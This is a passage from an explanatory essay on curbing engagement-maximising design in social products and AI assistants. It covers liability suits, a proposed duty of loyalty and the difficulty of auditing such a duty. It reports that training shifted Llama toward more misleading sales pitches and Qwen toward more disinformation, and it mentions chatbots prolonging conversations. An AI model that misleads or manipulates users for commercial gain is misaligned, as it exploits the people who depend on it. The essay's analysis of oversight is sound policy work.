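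Neither sum is large for these companies, but thousands of other plaintiffs have made similar claims. If 2,000 of them won $6 million each, the total would be $12 billion. A company that expects such costs has a financial reason to adopt a protective design even if it reduces engagement, and no regulator has to specify the design. But liability comes years after the harm and only for harm that a plaintiff can prove. It is better suited to serious harm to one person, such as a teenager's depression, than to minor harm spread across many people, such as a million adults who each regret some of the evenings they spent on a product.

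Similar claims are now reaching assistants. Qazinform mentions that eight American states have sued OpenAI over the safety of ChatGPT.

### A duty of loyalty

Some legal scholars propose a broader rule. Doctors, lawyers and trustees must act in the interests of the people who depend on them, and may not exploit that dependence for their own gain. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argued in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law* (2021) that companies should have a similar duty to people who trust them with their data. The duty would forbid companies to use the data or design their products in ways that conflict with those people's best interests.

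In Anthropic's example of the user who cannot sleep, the duty would allow an assistant to recommend a mattress if a new one was likely to help, but not because a manufacturer had paid. The duty would also cover techniques that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a ban on infinite scrolling would not stop a chatbot from prolonging a conversation by promising one more thing. In this respect, the duty resembles the training methods that remove an incentive instead of filtering the results.

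*A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (Lina Khan and David Pozen, 2019) raised a basic objection to an earlier version of the idea. A company's directors already owe a duty to its shareholders. If the company earns its money from engagement, its shareholders and users want different things, and directors cannot be loyal to both. A law could put users first, but for an ad-funded feed this would effectively outlaw much of the business. The conflict is milder for a subscription service, and milder still for an independent agent that a user pays to filter a feed.

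The duty also does not specify which of a person's wishes the company should serve. Alice, who asked for help with healthy eating and later wanted junk food, could accuse her assistant of disloyalty whatever it did.

Even where the user's interest is clear, an assistant's loyalty is hard to audit. A good doctor and a corrupt one often prescribe the same drug, and an outsider can tell them apart only by looking at many patients. An auditor would have to compare the assistant's answers with those it would have given without the commercial incentive, and would need many answers if the influence is slight. After training, 2.6% of Llama's sales pitches were misleading, up from 2.3%. An auditor would need about 36,000 pitches from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. Detecting the much larger rise in disinformation in Qwen's social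 media posts would take about 500 posts from each version.

A computer can easily generate 36,000 pitches, but the auditor would also need the version without the incentive, which only the company has. Someone would also have to be able to recognise a disloyal answer. El and Zou could compare each pitch with a product description, but advice on insomnia has no such reference, and a dozen different answers might be reasonable.

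A regulator could avoid part of this problem by auditing the company's decisions as well as the assistant's answers. It could require the company to record which metrics it used to train each version and choose it for release, and ban the use of ad revenue or return visits as metrics. An inspector could check those records without judging conversations. A company could still comply on paper while using a proxy that closely tracks return visits. Bakhshi and colleagues, for example, openly chose a survey question because it predicted return visits well.
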